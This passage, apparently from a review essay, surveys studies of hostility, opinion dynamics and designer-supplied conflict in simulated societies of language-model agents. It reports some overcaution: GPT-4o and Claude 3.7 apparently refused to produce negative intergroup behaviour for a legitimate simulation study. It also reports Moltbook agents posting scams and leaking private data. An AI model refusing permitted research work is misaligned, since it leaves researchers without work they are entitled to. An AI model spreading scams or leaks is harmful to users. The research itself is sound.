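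The most detailed study of hostility, *MoltNet* (Feng, Huang and colleagues, 2026), followed 148,000 agents through the site's first month. The researchers used a model to label each text for conflict, which they defined as open antagonism towards another agent. The agents' posts contained about as much conflict as Reddit posts, but people were much more hostile in comments than in posts, while agents were not. Most of the agents' hostile comments got no reply, and the replies to the rest were mostly neutral. Feng and colleagues conclude that agents disengage where people would escalate.

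Even so, hostility clustered within threads. When the opening post was hostile, 13.7% of the comments were hostile, against 3.6% otherwise. When the first comment was hostile, 25.9% of the replies to it were hostile, against 11.1% otherwise. Feng and colleagues call this contagion, which may be partly right. But some subjects draw hostility from everyone who discusses them, and on those subjects hostile comments would follow a hostile post even if the agents did not influence one another. This clustering is compatible with the low overall level of hostility, because even after a hostile first comment about three-quarters of the replies were not hostile.

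Ben chaabane, Herath and Shrestha (2026), in *Comparing Sentiment Contagion in AI-Agent and Human Social Networks*, found a similar pattern in 2.9 million Moltbook posts, though they measured negative sentiment rather than hostility. Negative posts attracted 3.6 times as many comments as neutral ones, so agents did not avoid them. Of the replies to negative posts and comments, 53% were neutral and 30% were negative. About 20% of all comments were negative, so a reply to something negative was about 1.5 times as likely to be negative as the average comment. They found little evidence that negative sentiment on one day increased it the next.

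Silence after a hostile comment on Moltbook does not by itself show restraint, because comments there often went unanswered. Zerhoudi, Ghosh Dastidar and colleagues (2026) found in *Form Without Function* that in 85.6% of threads with comments, no comment received a reply, and that 91.4% of authors never commented under their own posts. The silence would be evidence that agents were disengaging from hostility only if hostile comments went unanswered more often than friendly ones.

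The software explains much of this. Every half hour an agent on Moltbook fetches a checklist from the site and works through it, and until about 1 March the list had no step for checking replies to its own posts. An agent that doesn't check replies can't be drawn into an argument by them. Zerhoudi and colleagues also found that 64.6% of comments had no argumentative connection to what they were answering, which suggests that many of these agents were ignoring each other's points more than agreeing with them. Only 0.01% of the links between messages were conflicts, but the classifier learned from human debates and social media, so it may miss objections softened with compliments.

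Zerhoudi and colleagues compared the agents' behaviour over 40 days, before and after six changes to the site's instructions. Posting volume, spam and voting shifted with the instructions, but the sycophantic tone stayed, and the researchers attribute it to the models. That is reasonable, but the instructions also urged agents to "be the friend who shows up", so they encouraged friendliness much as Smallville's personas did.

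The agents were friendly in tone but still posted harmful content. Zerhoudi and colleagues had software label 2.5 million posts and comments, using 44,376 hand-labelled posts as a guide. It classed 3.1% as toxic (insults and harassment), 17.3% as manipulative and 7.2% as malicious, a category that includes scams and leaks of private data. In discussions of money and tokens, it classed 48% of items as malicious. Ten accounts were responsible for a fifth of all the items in those three classes. A toxicity score like the one Chakraborty and colleagues used responds to abusive language, so it can miss a politely worded scam.

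## Agents given opposing opinions

Most characters in the chatrooms had no position to defend. Other researchers have given agents opposite opinions at the start and tracked those opinions over time. The agents disagree when they meet, but whether the disagreement lasts depends on the model, the rules of the conversation and the wording of the statement under discussion. No agent gains anything when an opponent gives way, so the experiments study expressed disagreement without a conflict of interest.

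### Opponents in conversation

Mooney, Woldense and colleagues (2025), in *Are LLM Agents Behaviorally Coherent?*, tested whether agents' conversations match their stated views. They gave each agent a short demographic persona and, for most agents, added a line that tilted them for or against one of nine topics, from Coca-Cola versus Pepsi to immigration. Then they surveyed each agent alone. The agent rated a statement such as "Taxes help to meet the needs of society" from 1 (complete disagreement) to 5 (complete agreement). It also answered nine yes-or-no questions about its openness, meaning how easily others can sway it. The researchers then paired agents with different combinations of views and openness, and each pair talked for up to five turns per agent. A second model scored from 1 to 5 how far the two agreed at the end.

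When Gemma-3-12B, an open model from Google, played every agent, pairs with identical views scored 3.76 on average. The score fell steadily as views diverged, to 1.90 for pairs with opposite views. In one example, a fan of spring and a fan of autumn contradicted each other in every turn and got the lowest score throughout. A model can therefore play two people who disagree throughout a conversation, at least a short one.

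Mooney and colleagues also looked at pairs in which both agents had instructions to hold a firm view, such as liking Coca-Cola and abhorring Pepsi. Compared with all other pairs, these instructions raised agreement by 0.48 between agents who already thought alike, as one would expect. They also raised agreement between opponents, by 0.20. This rise is small, and the opponents still disagreed, scoring around 2 out of 5, but agreement should have fallen because committed people tend to harden when they meet the other side. Among pairs with opposite views, those with the lowest openness agreed the most, which also suggests that the agents were less stubborn than their descriptions.

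A third result may reflect the judge more than the agents. Two agents who both strongly favoured a statement scored 4.8 on average, while two who both strongly rejected it scored only 2.6, even though they also shared a view. In one of the published examples, both agents prefer autumn. One says "Nah, Fall's the best", the other complains that spring is muddy and full of sneezes, and the judge gives them a 2. In another, two agents who both reject the claim that beaches are better than mountains say how much they like mountains, and the judge gives them a 4 and then 5s. The judge may have been scoring a "no" to the statement as a "no" to the partner. If so, the average of 3.76 for identical views is too low, because it includes these pairs, and the gap between agents who agree and agents who disagree is wider than the headline figures show.

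The nine models in the study were small and open, with between 0.6 and 12 billion weights. In five of them, agents agreed less as their views diverged. Only Llama-3.1-8B responded to firm instructions as people would, with more agreement between allies and less between opponents. None passed the test on shared dislikes or the test requiring that topic make no difference when agents hold the same views. That second test is hard to pass with many conversations, because even a slight effect of topic counts as a failure. Small models also lose track of a role more easily, so these failures may not carry over to larger ones.

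### From a divided population to one opinion

Mooney and colleagues' pairs met only once. If opponents give a little ground at each meeting, a divided population could eventually agree. Cau, Pansanella and colleagues (2025), in *Language-Driven Opinion Dynamics in Agent-Based Simulations with LLMs*, followed 140 agents through 30 rounds of debate about the ship of Theseus, a puzzle that asks whether a ship is still the same ship after its crew has replaced every part. They chose it because it has no correct answer for a model to drift towards. One small model, either Mistral-7B or Llama-3-8B, played all the agents.

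Each agent held an opinion from 0 (strongly disagree) to 6 (strongly agree) on a statement about the ship. In each conversation, one agent argued for its opinion, and the listener replied that it accepted, rejected or ignored the argument. Accepting moved the listener's opinion one step towards the speaker's, rejecting moved it one step away, and ignoring left it unchanged.

In one version, about half the agents started at 0 and the rest at 6. These populations always left the extremes and gathered around a single opinion, sometimes with a minority close by. That opinion was always some degree of agreement with the statement, whether the statement said that the ship was the same or that it was completely different.

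The published article, *Selective agreement, not sycophancy* (Cau and Pansanella, 2025), reports that the agents accepted some opinions far more readily than others. It therefore rejects Cau and colleagues' earlier suggestion that the agents were sycophantic and gave way to whoever was speaking. According to the revised manuscript, Mistral listeners accepted the speaker's view more than 60% of the time when the speaker was more favourable to the statement than they were, but as little as 20% of the time when the speaker was less favourable. Llama listeners showed the same tendency less strongly.

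This asymmetry is enough to bring a divided population into agreement. When an agent at 6 speaks to one at 0, the listener moves up more than six times in ten. When they swap roles, the agent at 6 moves down perhaps twice in ten. Rejection adds to the upward drift, because an agent that rejects a less favourable view moves further up the scale if it has room. After 30 rounds of 140 conversations, no agents are left at the bottom of the scale.

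Cau and colleagues also simulated agents that accept everything, and most of these ended at "strongly disagree", unlike the real populations. They count this as further evidence against sycophancy, but it is weak. If opinions start out evenly spread, a rule that treats both ends of the scale alike cannot favour one end, so the result probably depends on the starting mix or on a detail of the program, such as what it does when two agents already hold the same opinion. The difference in acceptance rates is stronger evidence, but it rules out only deference to the other speaker. The agents still tended strongly to say yes to the sentence in their prompt, which some readers would also call sycophancy.

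The convergence also had exceptions. When Llama agents started with evenly spread opinions and discussed the "different ship" statement, most ended in mild disagreement. When most Llama agents started strongly against the "same ship" statement, the agents remained split among several opinions.

*Collective Opinion Dynamics in Structured LLM Populations* (Cau, Failla and Rossetti, 2026), a follow-up with two newer small models, found a larger exception. The researchers placed 100 agents in networks and varied how often agents with opposing opinions met. Llama-3.2-3B populations drifted towards agreement, and faster when opponents met often. Gemma-3-4B populations that began split 50/50 between the two extremes were still split 50/50 after 100 rounds, however often opponents met. When the researchers told each listener how opinions were distributed among its neighbours, the Gemma agents began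 to move too, mostly towards agreement and mostly in networks where they often met opponents.

The frozen Gemma populations may not show a firm clash of views. Under the rules, an agent at 0 that rejects an argument should move down, but 0 is the bottom of the scale, so it stays there. An agent that ignores the argument also stays put. The flat line could therefore come from agents that strongly oppose each other or from agents that ignore each other.

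### Averaging or the model's own view

When two agents' opinions move closer together, the agents may have influenced each other, or the model behind both may have pulled them towards its default view. *When Is Emergent Consensus Real?* (Yang, June 2026) proposes a test that distinguishes these explanations using two quantities, the coupling gain and the prior pull.

The *coupling gain*, written γ, measures how strongly an agent's opinion follows a neighbour's. Yang gives an agent an opinion between 0 and 100, shows it a neighbour's opinion and asks it to update its own, then repeats this for many values of the neighbour's opinion. γ is the slope of the line through the answers. If the agent's answer rises by 2 points whenever the neighbour's opinion rises by 10, γ is 0.2. An agent ignores its neighbours at γ = 0 and copies them at γ = 1.

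The *prior pull* measures how strongly the model's default view, *p*, attracts the group. Yang finds *p* by asking the model about the claim outside any discussion. In Yang's description of a society, an agent's new opinion in each round is a weighted average of three things:

new opinion = γ × (neighbours' average) + (1 − γ − η) × (own starting opinion) + η × *p*

Here η is the weight of the default view in one round. If all agents have equal influence, listening to neighbours doesn't shift the group's average. Once opinions stop changing, the average *m* therefore satisfies *m* = γ*m* + (1 − γ − η)*m*₀ + η*p*, where *m*₀ is the starting average. Solving for *m* gives:

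*m* = (1 − κ) × *m*₀ + κ × *p*, where κ = η / (1 − γ)

The number κ measures how strongly the model's prior pulls the group over the whole discussion. At κ = 0 the group keeps its starting average opinion, and at κ = 1 it ends at the model's default view wherever it started.

Suppose Ines and Tom, the two bakers, rate the claim that rye bread is better than wheat. Ines starts at 40 and Tom at 80, so their average is 60. Both run on a model whose default view is 20, with γ = 0.2 and η = 0.2. After one round, Ines is at 0.2 × 80 + 0.6 × 40 + 0.2 × 20 = 44, and Tom is at 0.2 × 40 + 0.6 × 80 + 0.2 × 20 = 60. They settle at 40 and 60, with an average of 50. The formula gives the same average, since κ = 0.2 / 0.8 = 0.25 and 0.75 × 60 + 0.25 × 20 = 50.

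Without any prior pull (η = 0), they would settle at about 47 and 73, and the average would stay at 60. The gap between them shrinks with or without the pull, so an observer would report in both cases that they had moved closer together. Changing their starting opinions distinguishes the two cases. If Ines starts at 60 and Tom at 100, the prior pull leaves them at 55 and 75, with an average of 65. The starting average is 20 points higher than before, but the final average is only 15 points higher, a slope of 0.75, or 1 − κ. With pure averaging, the slope would be 1.

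Yang's test therefore starts the same society from many different average opinions and compares where it ends. If the final opinion is plotted against the starting average, a slope near 1 means the agents averaged their opinions, and a slope near 0 means the model's default determined the outcome.

The ship debates would probably come out near 0, because Cau and colleagues found that the starting mix of opinions had little lasting effect. But the default there can't have been a view about ships, since Mistral agents came to agree with both the original statement and its reversed version. *Disentangling Interaction and Bias Effects in Opinion Dynamics of Large Language Models*, a 2025 paper, separates a model's default stance on a topic from its tendency to agree with whatever statement the prompt contains. It adds a third bias, towards the stance of the agent that opens the conversation.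 Varying only the starting opinions can't distinguish the first two biases, so a researcher also has to reverse the statement, as Cau and colleagues did.

### Results for five larger models

Yang tested much larger models than the earlier studies did. In the table, a shift is the group's final average minus its starting average on the 100-point scale. The last column shows how far apart opinions remained after six agents debated in ordinary sentences for four rounds.

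| Model | Coupling gain, one neighbour | Shift, "vaccines are harmful" | Shift, "the Earth is flat" | Spread after group debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 0.43 | −6.5 | −18.4 | 59 to 76 |
| Qwen3.7 Max | 0.28 | no data | no data | 59 to 76 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 0.25 | −0.4 | −0.2 | 59 to 76 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.18 | −26.6 | −46.1 | 4.6 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.15 | −28.3 | −46.2 | 3.0 |

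On four debatable subjects (remote work, social media, nuclear power and genetically modified food), no group's average shifted by more than 1.5 points. The agents did average their opinions there, so the consensus was real in Yang's sense. On the two settled questions, the GPT-5.5 and Claude groups moved to the model's own view almost regardless of where they had started. For the flat-Earth claim, Claude's slope was −0.07, so κ was about 1. With a default view of about 2 and an average starting point of about 48, the formula predicts a shift of −46, and the measured shift was −46.2. (The agreement is less impressive than it looks, because a group that always ends near 2 must shift by about that much.)

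The default view on such claims is at the bottom of the scale, which could itself distort the result, so Yang also used facts whose answers lie away from the ends, such as the percentage of the Earth's surface covered by water (about 71). Qwen groups reached the same answer whether they started at 15 or at 90, and GPT-5.5 and Claude groups nearly did. DeepSeek and Gemini groups stayed close to where they started. Averaging is the more genuine social process, but here it left groups with a wrong answer that each agent could have corrected alone.

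Yang also replaced the neighbour with a number attributed to no one. The number's pull on the agents was about the same as a neighbour's, at 0.50 against 0.47 for DeepSeek and 0.09 against 0.11 for Claude. So, at least in this stripped-down task, the agents weren't giving way out of politeness to a peer.

None of the five models polarized on its own. Two camps drift apart only if agents move away from their opponents. Yang tested for this by confronting a strongly opinionated agent with a hostile neighbour. With every model, the agent either moved towards the neighbour or stayed where it was. When Yang set up two communities with opposite opinions, the gap between them shrank to between 38% and 55% of its original size. The gap persisted only when the prompt gave agents a confirmation bias, a preference for views like their own. It then ended at 102% to 109% of its original size, so even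 these agents hardly moved further apart.

The last column of the table shows that agents do not always converge. In ordinary language, DeepSeek, Gemini and Qwen groups remained about as split as two opposed camps can be, while Claude and GPT-5.5 groups almost reached consensus. The coupling gain from single neighbours would have predicted the reverse, since DeepSeek had the highest value and Claude the lowest. A better predictor was how far an agent's opinion moved when it read a whole group arguing against it. This group pull was 0.22 for Claude, 0.21 for GPT-5.5, and 0.01 or less for the other three. Across 16 models, agents ended up closer together when their model had a stronger group pull (the correlation with the remaining spread was −0.70), although Mixtral-8x22B had a strong pull and its agents still stayed split.

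So an agent can be easy to move in a one-on-one exchange of numbers and immovable in a debate. Mooney and colleagues' pairs exchanged numbers while Yang's groups debated, and the models also differed in size, so it is risky to infer how a society will behave from how its members behave in pairs. Yang's groups were also small and ran for only a few rounds, so some that stayed split might have converged later. Yang recorded positions but not tone, and given the positivity bias of simulated chatrooms, a group that stays split may still use friendly language.

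### How a slight bias becomes a consensus

In the experiments so far, the researchers assigned the opposing views. Without that, copies of one model are likely to start out with the same slight preference, and conversation can strengthen it. *Emergence of Biased Consensus in Multi-Agent LLM Debates* (Okawa, 2026) explains how this happens, using a model that physicists developed for magnets. In a magnet, each atom tends to line up with its neighbours, while heat jostles them out of line. Okawa treats agents that choose between two options in the same way. Their choices depend on each agent's own bias, its conformity (how strongly the others' choices attract it), and noise, which Okawa controls through the *temperature*, the setting that makes a model's word choices more or less random.

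Let *m* stand for the group's position, from −1 if everyone picks the first option to +1 if everyone picks the second. In a simplified form of Okawa's equation, the position in the next round is

next *m* = tanh(*c* × *m* + *b*)

where *b* is the bias and *c* is conformity multiplied by the number of agents each one observes, both divided by the temperature. The function tanh keeps the result between −1 and +1. When *c* is below 1, a slight bias stays slight. When it is above 1, the group amplifies it.

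With a bias of *b* = 0.05, a group that starts at *m* = 0 moves to *m* = 0.05 after one round, so about 52.5% of the agents pick the second option. If *c* = 2, *m* rises to 0.15, 0.33, 0.62, 0.86 and 0.94 over the next five rounds. By the sixth round about 97% of the agents agree, though hardly any had a real preference. If *c* = 0.5, the group settles near *m* = 0.10, a split of 55 to 45. In real debates, which have only a handful of agents, the switch from one pattern to the other is gradual.

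Okawa saw this pattern when ten GPT-4.1 Nano agents proposed stock portfolios and revised them after seeing each other's proposals. At low temperatures, a modest initial preference for American companies became a consensus within one or two rounds, and the portfolios earned less. At high temperatures, the preference stayed closer to its initial level. A simpler task, in which agents chose between the letters O and I, gave the same result. Neither letter was better, so any consensus came from the model's bias and the agents' conformity.

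This gives agents in a one-model society another way to agree without sharing values, caring about each other or even being polite. The prompt may contribute to the agreement, however, because in the simpler tasks each agent saw a list of the others' answers and an instruction to update its own.

Okawa also estimated conformity for several models from their debates. DeepSeek V3 had the highest value, consistent with the high one-on-one coupling that Yang later measured for a newer DeepSeek model. Llama and the base version of Qwen had positive values and almost no bias on a task involving gender stereotypes. The GPT models had negative values, which would mean that they lean slightly away from the others' choices. This is hard to reconcile with the GPT-4.1 Nano groups, whose bias grew at low temperatures, because negative conformity should shrink a bias. The estimates may depend on the task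 or the temperature, so they are more useful for rough comparison than as measures of fixed traits.

Because the agents in a one-model society share a bias and a level of conformity, mixing different agents should weaken the consensus. Okawa tested this with groups of three. When all three ran on the same model (GPT-4.1, Llama 405B or DeepSeek), the group's final position ranged from −0.7 to 0.5, depending on the model and on how strongly Okawa tilted the choice towards one letter. Groups that mixed the models ranged only from −0.5 to 0.2. Okawa predicted the mixed groups' positions from the one-model groups alone, and the predictions were close. The mixed groups reached partial agreement because agents with different biases and levels of conformity don't all switch sides at the same point.

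Okawa found a similar effect within a single model. When copies of the model ran at slightly different temperatures, between 1.3 and 1.7, the group became less biased and made better decisions, both in choosing stocks and in judging which of two answers was better. Some of the uniformity of a one-model society may therefore come from identical settings, which a designer can vary without adding a second model. But in both experiments, variety weakened the agents' agreement without making them oppose each other, so a designer who wants open conflict still has to ask for it in the prompt.

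## Conflict supplied by the designer

Designers of simulated societies often add conflict themselves, because language models tend to leave it out even when they write fiction. For *Are Large Language Models Capable of Generating Human-Level Narratives?* (2024), Tian, Huang and colleagues had GPT-4 write synopses for 819 films from their genres, opening situations and reworded titles. Annotators classified a sample of the human and machine plots by how the main character's fortunes rose and fell. Plots in which the character steadily loses everything made up 14.6% of the human synopses and 1.3% of GPT-4's. Plots that end in a second fall after a recovery made up 9.3% of the human synopses and 1.7% of GPT-4's.

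For *AI-generated stories favour stability over change*, Rettberg and Wigers (2025) asked gpt-4o-mini for 50 stories for each of 236 countries. In most of them, somebody in a small town settles a minor problem by reviving a tradition and organising a community event, similar to Smallville's Valentine's Day party.

Models from early 2026 still write this way. In *Spoiler Alert*, Sui, Zhu and colleagues (2026) had a model read stories sentence by sentence and guess the ending 100 times at each point, then counted the wrong guesses. In the last fifth of stories from *The New Yorker*, 61% of the guesses were still wrong, compared with 22% for stories by ten leading models. This measures suspense, not conflict. One *New Yorker* story scored well below the models' average because so little happens in it, and a bitter feud with an obvious winner would score low too.

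*Narrative Flattening* (2026) links the flatness to post-training. In one of its examples, a painter wakes after an uncanny night, and a person, a base model and a post-trained model each continue the story. Emotionally charged text makes up 49.4% of the person's continuation, 41.7% of the base model's and 17.0% of the post-trained model's. More training can also have the opposite effect. *Fabula* (2026) describes an experiment in which models trained further on particular authors' work imitated those authors well enough to satisfy expert judges.

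### A second voice and a director

*The Drama Machine* (Magee, Arora and colleagues, 2024) argues that simulated characters stay static because they have no inner conflict. The researchers therefore use two models for one character. The Ego speaks to the other person in the scene, while the Superego reads both sides of the conversation at set intervals and criticises what the Ego has heard and said. They staged a job-style interview and a detective story with and without the Superego, and found the characters more nuanced and adaptive with it. They call the work exploratory, and two short plays can't show how reliable the effect is. The Superego also has nothing to win or lose, so it creates conflict within a character but no conflict of interest between characters.

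*StoryVerse* (Wang, Zhou and Ledo, 2024) gives the writer more control over events by letting them define "abstract acts". Each act has a goal, such as "a character gets into a life-threatening accident", conditions for when it may happen, and placeholders for characters the writer has not yet chosen. At every step, the software checks whether any act is ready. If one is, a component called the Act Director takes over and plans the characters' actions. Otherwise, the characters continue their ordinary simulated lives.

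The director drafts a plan and then collects three kinds of criticism. One model call judges whether the plot is coherent, a trial run checks whether the game allows the actions, and a model speaking for each character judges whether that character has a motive. The third check could matter a lot for conflict, since a kindly baker has no obvious reason to betray a friend and the director would have to invent one. But this check is only advisory, so an executable plan can go ahead even if a character still lacks a motive.

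Wang and colleagues tried four acts on the theme that kindness is never wasted: a character has an accident, another rescues the first, the rescuer gets into trouble, and the first character returns the favour. In a world with an ant, a dove and a hunter, the ant fell into the water and the dove saved it. Then the director brought in the hunter, whom the writer's acts had not mentioned, to threaten the dove. The same acts in a three-person version of Smallville produced much milder dangers. Eddy injured his ankle, and Abigail helped him. Abigail then accidentally ruined some of her artwork and lost her motivation, which Eddy's music restored.

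An instruction about mortal danger produced only a sprain and a creative slump. The model may have softened the danger, or there may have been no hunter and no dangerous actions in the village. A writer who specifies only the outline of a conflict leaves its severity to the model and the setting.

Concordia's game master can also act as a director. Vezhnevets and colleagues suggest casting one agent as the protagonist and another as the antagonist, and telling the antagonist about later events that the protagonist doesn't know about. This gives the antagonist an advantage that an instruction to be unpleasant would not.

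### Nudging a simulation that has stalled

Some simulations lack conflict because the event meant to cause it never happens. If a manager never announces a promotion, for example, the employees have nothing to compete for. In *AgentDynEx*, Ma, Sahni and colleagues (2025) ran four scenarios seven times each, including employees competing for a promotion and students facing a new rule on late homework. Only six of the 28 runs finished within 25 minutes without logical errors or impossible actions. Professors forgot to announce the homework, so the students waited. Friends planning a surprise party noticed a bird and discussed it for the rest of the run.

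Ma and colleagues built a system that watches for such failures. The designer lists milestones that a run should reach and signs that it has gone wrong. Every minute, a model compares the simulation's log with the list. If the run has stalled, the model may move an agent to another place or have an agent say something. The other agents perceive this as an ordinary event and decide for themselves how to react, so the model can have the professor remind the class about the deadline, but it can't make a student cheat.

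The evaluation covered seven new scenarios under six conditions and scored runs from 0 to 5 for milestones reached. When the system had revised the scenario after a trial run, the average score was 1.14 without nudges, 2.71 with automatic nudges, and 4.86 when a person chose the nudges. A person notices slow drift that the software misses, but may also be tempted to steer the run towards a preferred outcome.

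Nudged runs contained unscripted social behaviour about as often as the others. This comparison doesn't measure conflict, because the behaviour included friendly acts such as helping a friend find a date for the prom. Each combination of scenario and condition also had only one run.

Five former teaching assistants then used the system to re-create classroom conflicts they had experienced. One simulated a student who was dissatisfied with a partner's work. In the first version, the professor stepped in before the quarrel could develop. The participant changed the scenario so that the students worked outside the classroom, away from the professor. In the next run, the student waited for the absent partner, grew frustrated and went to the professor.

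Another participant had the opposite problem. A simulated student, frustrated with a teaching assistant, behaved so aggressively that the participant thought a real student would probably have faced disciplinary action. GPT-4.1 and Claude Opus 4 also produced too much conflict in the simulated meetings described earlier. Designers who ask these models for conflict may be unable to get a realistic amount.

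### Characters with hostile traits

The most direct method is to write hostility into the persona. Keluskar, Bhattacharjee and Liu (2026), in *When Does Personality Composition Matter for Multi-Agent LLM Teams?*, did this by varying agreeableness, one of the five broad traits psychologists use to describe personality. Their low-agreeableness prompt told every agent in a team that it was very unkind, selfish, cold, harsh and so on. The high-agreeableness prompt used the opposite adjectives.

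Three agents then wrote software together, and a model classified each thing they said as a question, a disagreement, a suggestion or an acknowledgement. In a separate task, a buyer and a seller haggled over a product, so every dollar one gained cost the other a dollar. The table shows what share of the coding teams' talk was disagreement and what share of the negotiations ended in a deal.

| Prompt | GPT-4o: disagreement | Claude Sonnet 4: disagreement | DeepSeek V3.1: disagreement | GPT-4o: deals | Claude Sonnet 4: deals | DeepSeek V3.1: deals |
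|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No trait | 0% | 2% | 3% | 37% | 31% | 18% |
| High agreeableness | 0% | 1% | 1% | 71% | 60% | 26% |
| Low agreeableness | 45% | 51% | 10% | 1% | 0% | 0% |

A fourth model, Grok-3, went from 0% disagreement to 51% but never closed a deal under any prompt. The hostile adjectives greatly changed how three of the four models talked, while the kind ones barely changed any of them. Keluskar and colleagues suggest that training has already made the models about as agreeable as they can get, so a prompt can only make them less agreeable. They had no base models to test this on.

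A floor effect could explain part of the asymmetry, since disagreement can't fall below zero. But acknowledgements could have risen much further than they did in GPT-4o teams, where they went from 56% to 58%. The idea that agreeableness is already at its maximum does hold for what the agents say.

Describing the agents with kind adjectives nearly doubled the number of deals in the haggling for GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4, even though accepting an offer can cost an agent money. These models apparently had little room to become more polite but considerable room to become more willing to concede. If so, the warm tone of a one-model society is weaker evidence of its agents' generosity than it seems.

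The hostile GPT-4o hagglers didn't simply refuse to play. They moved away from their opening price in 90% of runs, against 95% without a trait prompt, and then almost never accepted an offer. Their stubbornness ruined other work as well. In a task where five agents developed research ideas together, hostile GPT-4o teams reached 3.5 milestones on average instead of 10.5. Putting a single hostile agent in the leading position of an otherwise ordinary team kept the figure at 9.7, so a designer can add a critic without wrecking the group. (The same agent in the next position brought it down to 4.2.)

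Because the word "unkind" may do more than describe a trait, Keluskar and colleagues also tried a milder prompt, in which the agent was direct, candid, sceptical of consensus and more interested in efficiency than in diplomacy. GPT-4o and Grok-3 teams again expressed no disagreement, while DeepSeek teams disagreed about as much as they had under the hostile wording. Deals still fell, to 16% for GPT-4o, 10% for Claude Sonnet 4 and 7% for DeepSeek. The blunt GPT-4o agents bargained harder without arguing more in their teams.

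### Characters who feel threatened

Abdurahman, Karimi-Malekabadi and colleagues (2025), in *Realistic threat perception drives intergroup conflict*, introduced hostility into Smallville. They randomly assigned its 25 residents to Group A or Group B, labels with no history or meaning, and simulated three days of their lives. The researchers varied whether residents perceived a *realistic* threat, to safety and resources, and whether they perceived a *symbolic* threat, to values and traditions. They ran each of the four combinations ten times, for 40 simulations in total.

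The software created a threat by repeatedly adding a statement to each agent's perceptions and memories, for example that the agent strongly felt physically threatened by the other group. Where a threat was absent, the agents were told that they did not feel it. The control town therefore doesn't quite show how agents behave without intervention.

A larger Mistral model labelled each action as hostile or not. Realistic threat raised the rate of hostile actions by an estimated 0.33 on a logarithmic scale, or about 39% more hostile actions per hour if the analysis codes each threat as present or absent. Symbolic threat added 0.16 on the same scale when it was the only threat, and almost nothing when realistic threat was also present. Friendly or neutral contact that the agents started between the groups predicted less hostility in the following hour.

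Hateful speech also increased under threat, but it didn't predict later hostile actions, whereas favouritism towards one's own group did. Asking residents whom they trusted would therefore have given better early warning of trouble in this town than counting their insults.

Abdurahman and colleagues ran the town on Mistral Small, an open model with 24 billion weights, because in preliminary tests GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 either showed no hostility or refused to produce negative behaviour between the groups. Mistral Small was also trained as an assistant, but with comparatively few restrictions.

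The finding therefore applies to a model that the researchers chose because it could be hostile. The same threats would apparently have produced peace in a town run on GPT-4o, and a researcher might have concluded that perceived threat doesn't lead to conflict. When a model has been trained to be mild, a peaceful simulation may be no evidence of whether the situation would provoke people. However, Abdurahman and colleagues report no figures for these tests, and different prompts might have drawn more hostility from both models.

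GPT-4o is also one of the models that disagreed in nearly half of their statements when Keluskar and colleagues described them as unkind, so its training did not remove its ability to object. The training seems to have suppressed a narrower tendency, hostility towards people because of their group, which developers have good reason to discourage. Agents in a GPT-4o society could therefore argue bitterly about code without ever developing a feud between two halves of a town.

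Abdurahman and colleagues also recorded Mistral Small's internal activity while it produced hostile and non-hostile responses, and took the average difference as a "hostility" direction. Adding that direction to the model's activity in new scenes raised the hostility of its responses from 1.63 to 4.44 on a 5-point scale. The threat statements alone moved the model's activity along the same direction before the agents had met anybody, so part of the hostility in the town may have come directly from the wording of the statements. But the wording can't explain the whole pattern, because symbolic statements moved the activity further than realistic ones, while realistic ones led to more hostile actions.

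### A world with food and land

Dai, Zhang and colleagues' *Artificial Leviathan* (2024) gives its agents something to fight over. Nine agents start with 2 units of food and 10 of land each, and eat 1 unit of food a day. Each day an agent can farm, trade, donate or rob. A robbery victim can concede or resist, with a chance of winning that depends on relative strength. Conceding makes the robber the victim's permanent superior, who is supposed to provide protection in return.

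The researchers tested whether the agents would move from a war of all against all to peace under a sovereign, as the philosopher Thomas Hobbes described, and the agents did. Across 85 runs, robbery attempts made up 39.1% of actions before all the agents had submitted to one ruler and 3.7% afterwards. Trade rose from 13.2% to 22.8%, and no agent ever donated anything.

The model gpt-3.5-turbo played these robbers, and it had also played Smallville's courteous residents. Assistant training had therefore not made it incapable of conflict, and much of Smallville's peace must have come from its script.

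The farming yields don't support scarcity as an explanation for the robberies, though Dai and colleagues partly credit it. An agent's harvest equals its land multiplied by a random number between 0 and 1, so an agent with 10 units of land harvests 5 units of food on an average day and eats one. Nine agents who did nothing but farm would soon have a large surplus.

The prompt explains the robberies better. It told agents that they were self-centred and unrestrained by ethical considerations, and that they should rob when their food fell below one unit. It also suggested that they could gain food by robbing in the beginning, and it counted victories in battle towards social standing. When the researchers limited the model to its likeliest responses, the agents did nothing except rob and resist, so robbery was close to the model's default under this prompt. Dai and colleagues attribute the absence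 of donations to the self-interested instructions.

Each agent also had an aggressiveness score, and changing the scores made little difference. A score of 0.7 seems to influence a model much less than the word "harsh" does.

The rules also helped bring about the peace. Submission was permanent, and an agent's followers also submitted to its new superior, so power could only become more concentrated and the only stable outcome was a single ruler. Subordinates couldn't refuse to let a superior rob them, and robbing them brought the superior no extra standing, which removed much of the reason to fight. The agents still had to decide when to concede, and those with very short memories took over 90 days on average to unite or never did.

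### Capacity and disposition

Whether supplied conflict is a defect depends on what the simulation is for. Vezhnevets and colleagues adapt a classification of tabletop role-players to distinguish three purposes. A *dramatist* wants a good story and may let the game master choose a satisfying outcome over the one that would follow from earlier events. An *evaluationist* wants to compare AI systems, which requires the same starting conditions for each and a clear measure of success. A *simulationist* wants a small world in which events follow from their causes as they would in reality. The same software can serve all three purposes, but Vezhnevets and colleagues argue that a single scenario can't serve them equally well.

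By this standard, StoryVerse's director does nothing wrong when it sends a hunter after the dove, and Keluskar and colleagues may legitimately make whole teams unkind, since they do the same to every model they compare. The problem arises when researchers write conflict into a simulation, as a dramatist would, and then treat it as something the simulation produced. If researchers constantly tell the residents of a simulated town that they feel threatened, the simulation can show how that feeling spreads through plans and conversations, but not that the residents would have come to feel threatened without being told.

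Hostility that arises from the situation alone is better evidence of how the model tends to behave than hostility written into the prompt. If the prompt calls Tom the baker a thief and he steals Ines's flour, the designer learns that the model can write a thief. If the prompt never mentions theft, but Tom runs out of flour and takes some of hers at night, the designer learns something about what the model tends to do under pressure.

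Some models robbed, argued or refused every deal, so an inability to write conflict can't explain why one-model societies built on them are peaceful. It could still explain the lack of hostility between groups in societies built on GPT-4o and Claude 3.7.

Most of the experiments fall between Tom's two thefts. In the haggling task, the adjectives described the agents but didn't instruct them, and the agents had a real conflict of interest over the price. The models already haggled without the adjectives, so the adjectives changed how far the agents would go but didn't create the conflict.

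The prompt gave residents of the threatened town a feeling of threat but no actual threat, and it left their response open. One resident warned another that Group B was taking their homes, although the researchers had given Group B no such plan. The hostility came partly from agents reacting to each other's attacks and partly from agents continuing the story that the prompt had begun.

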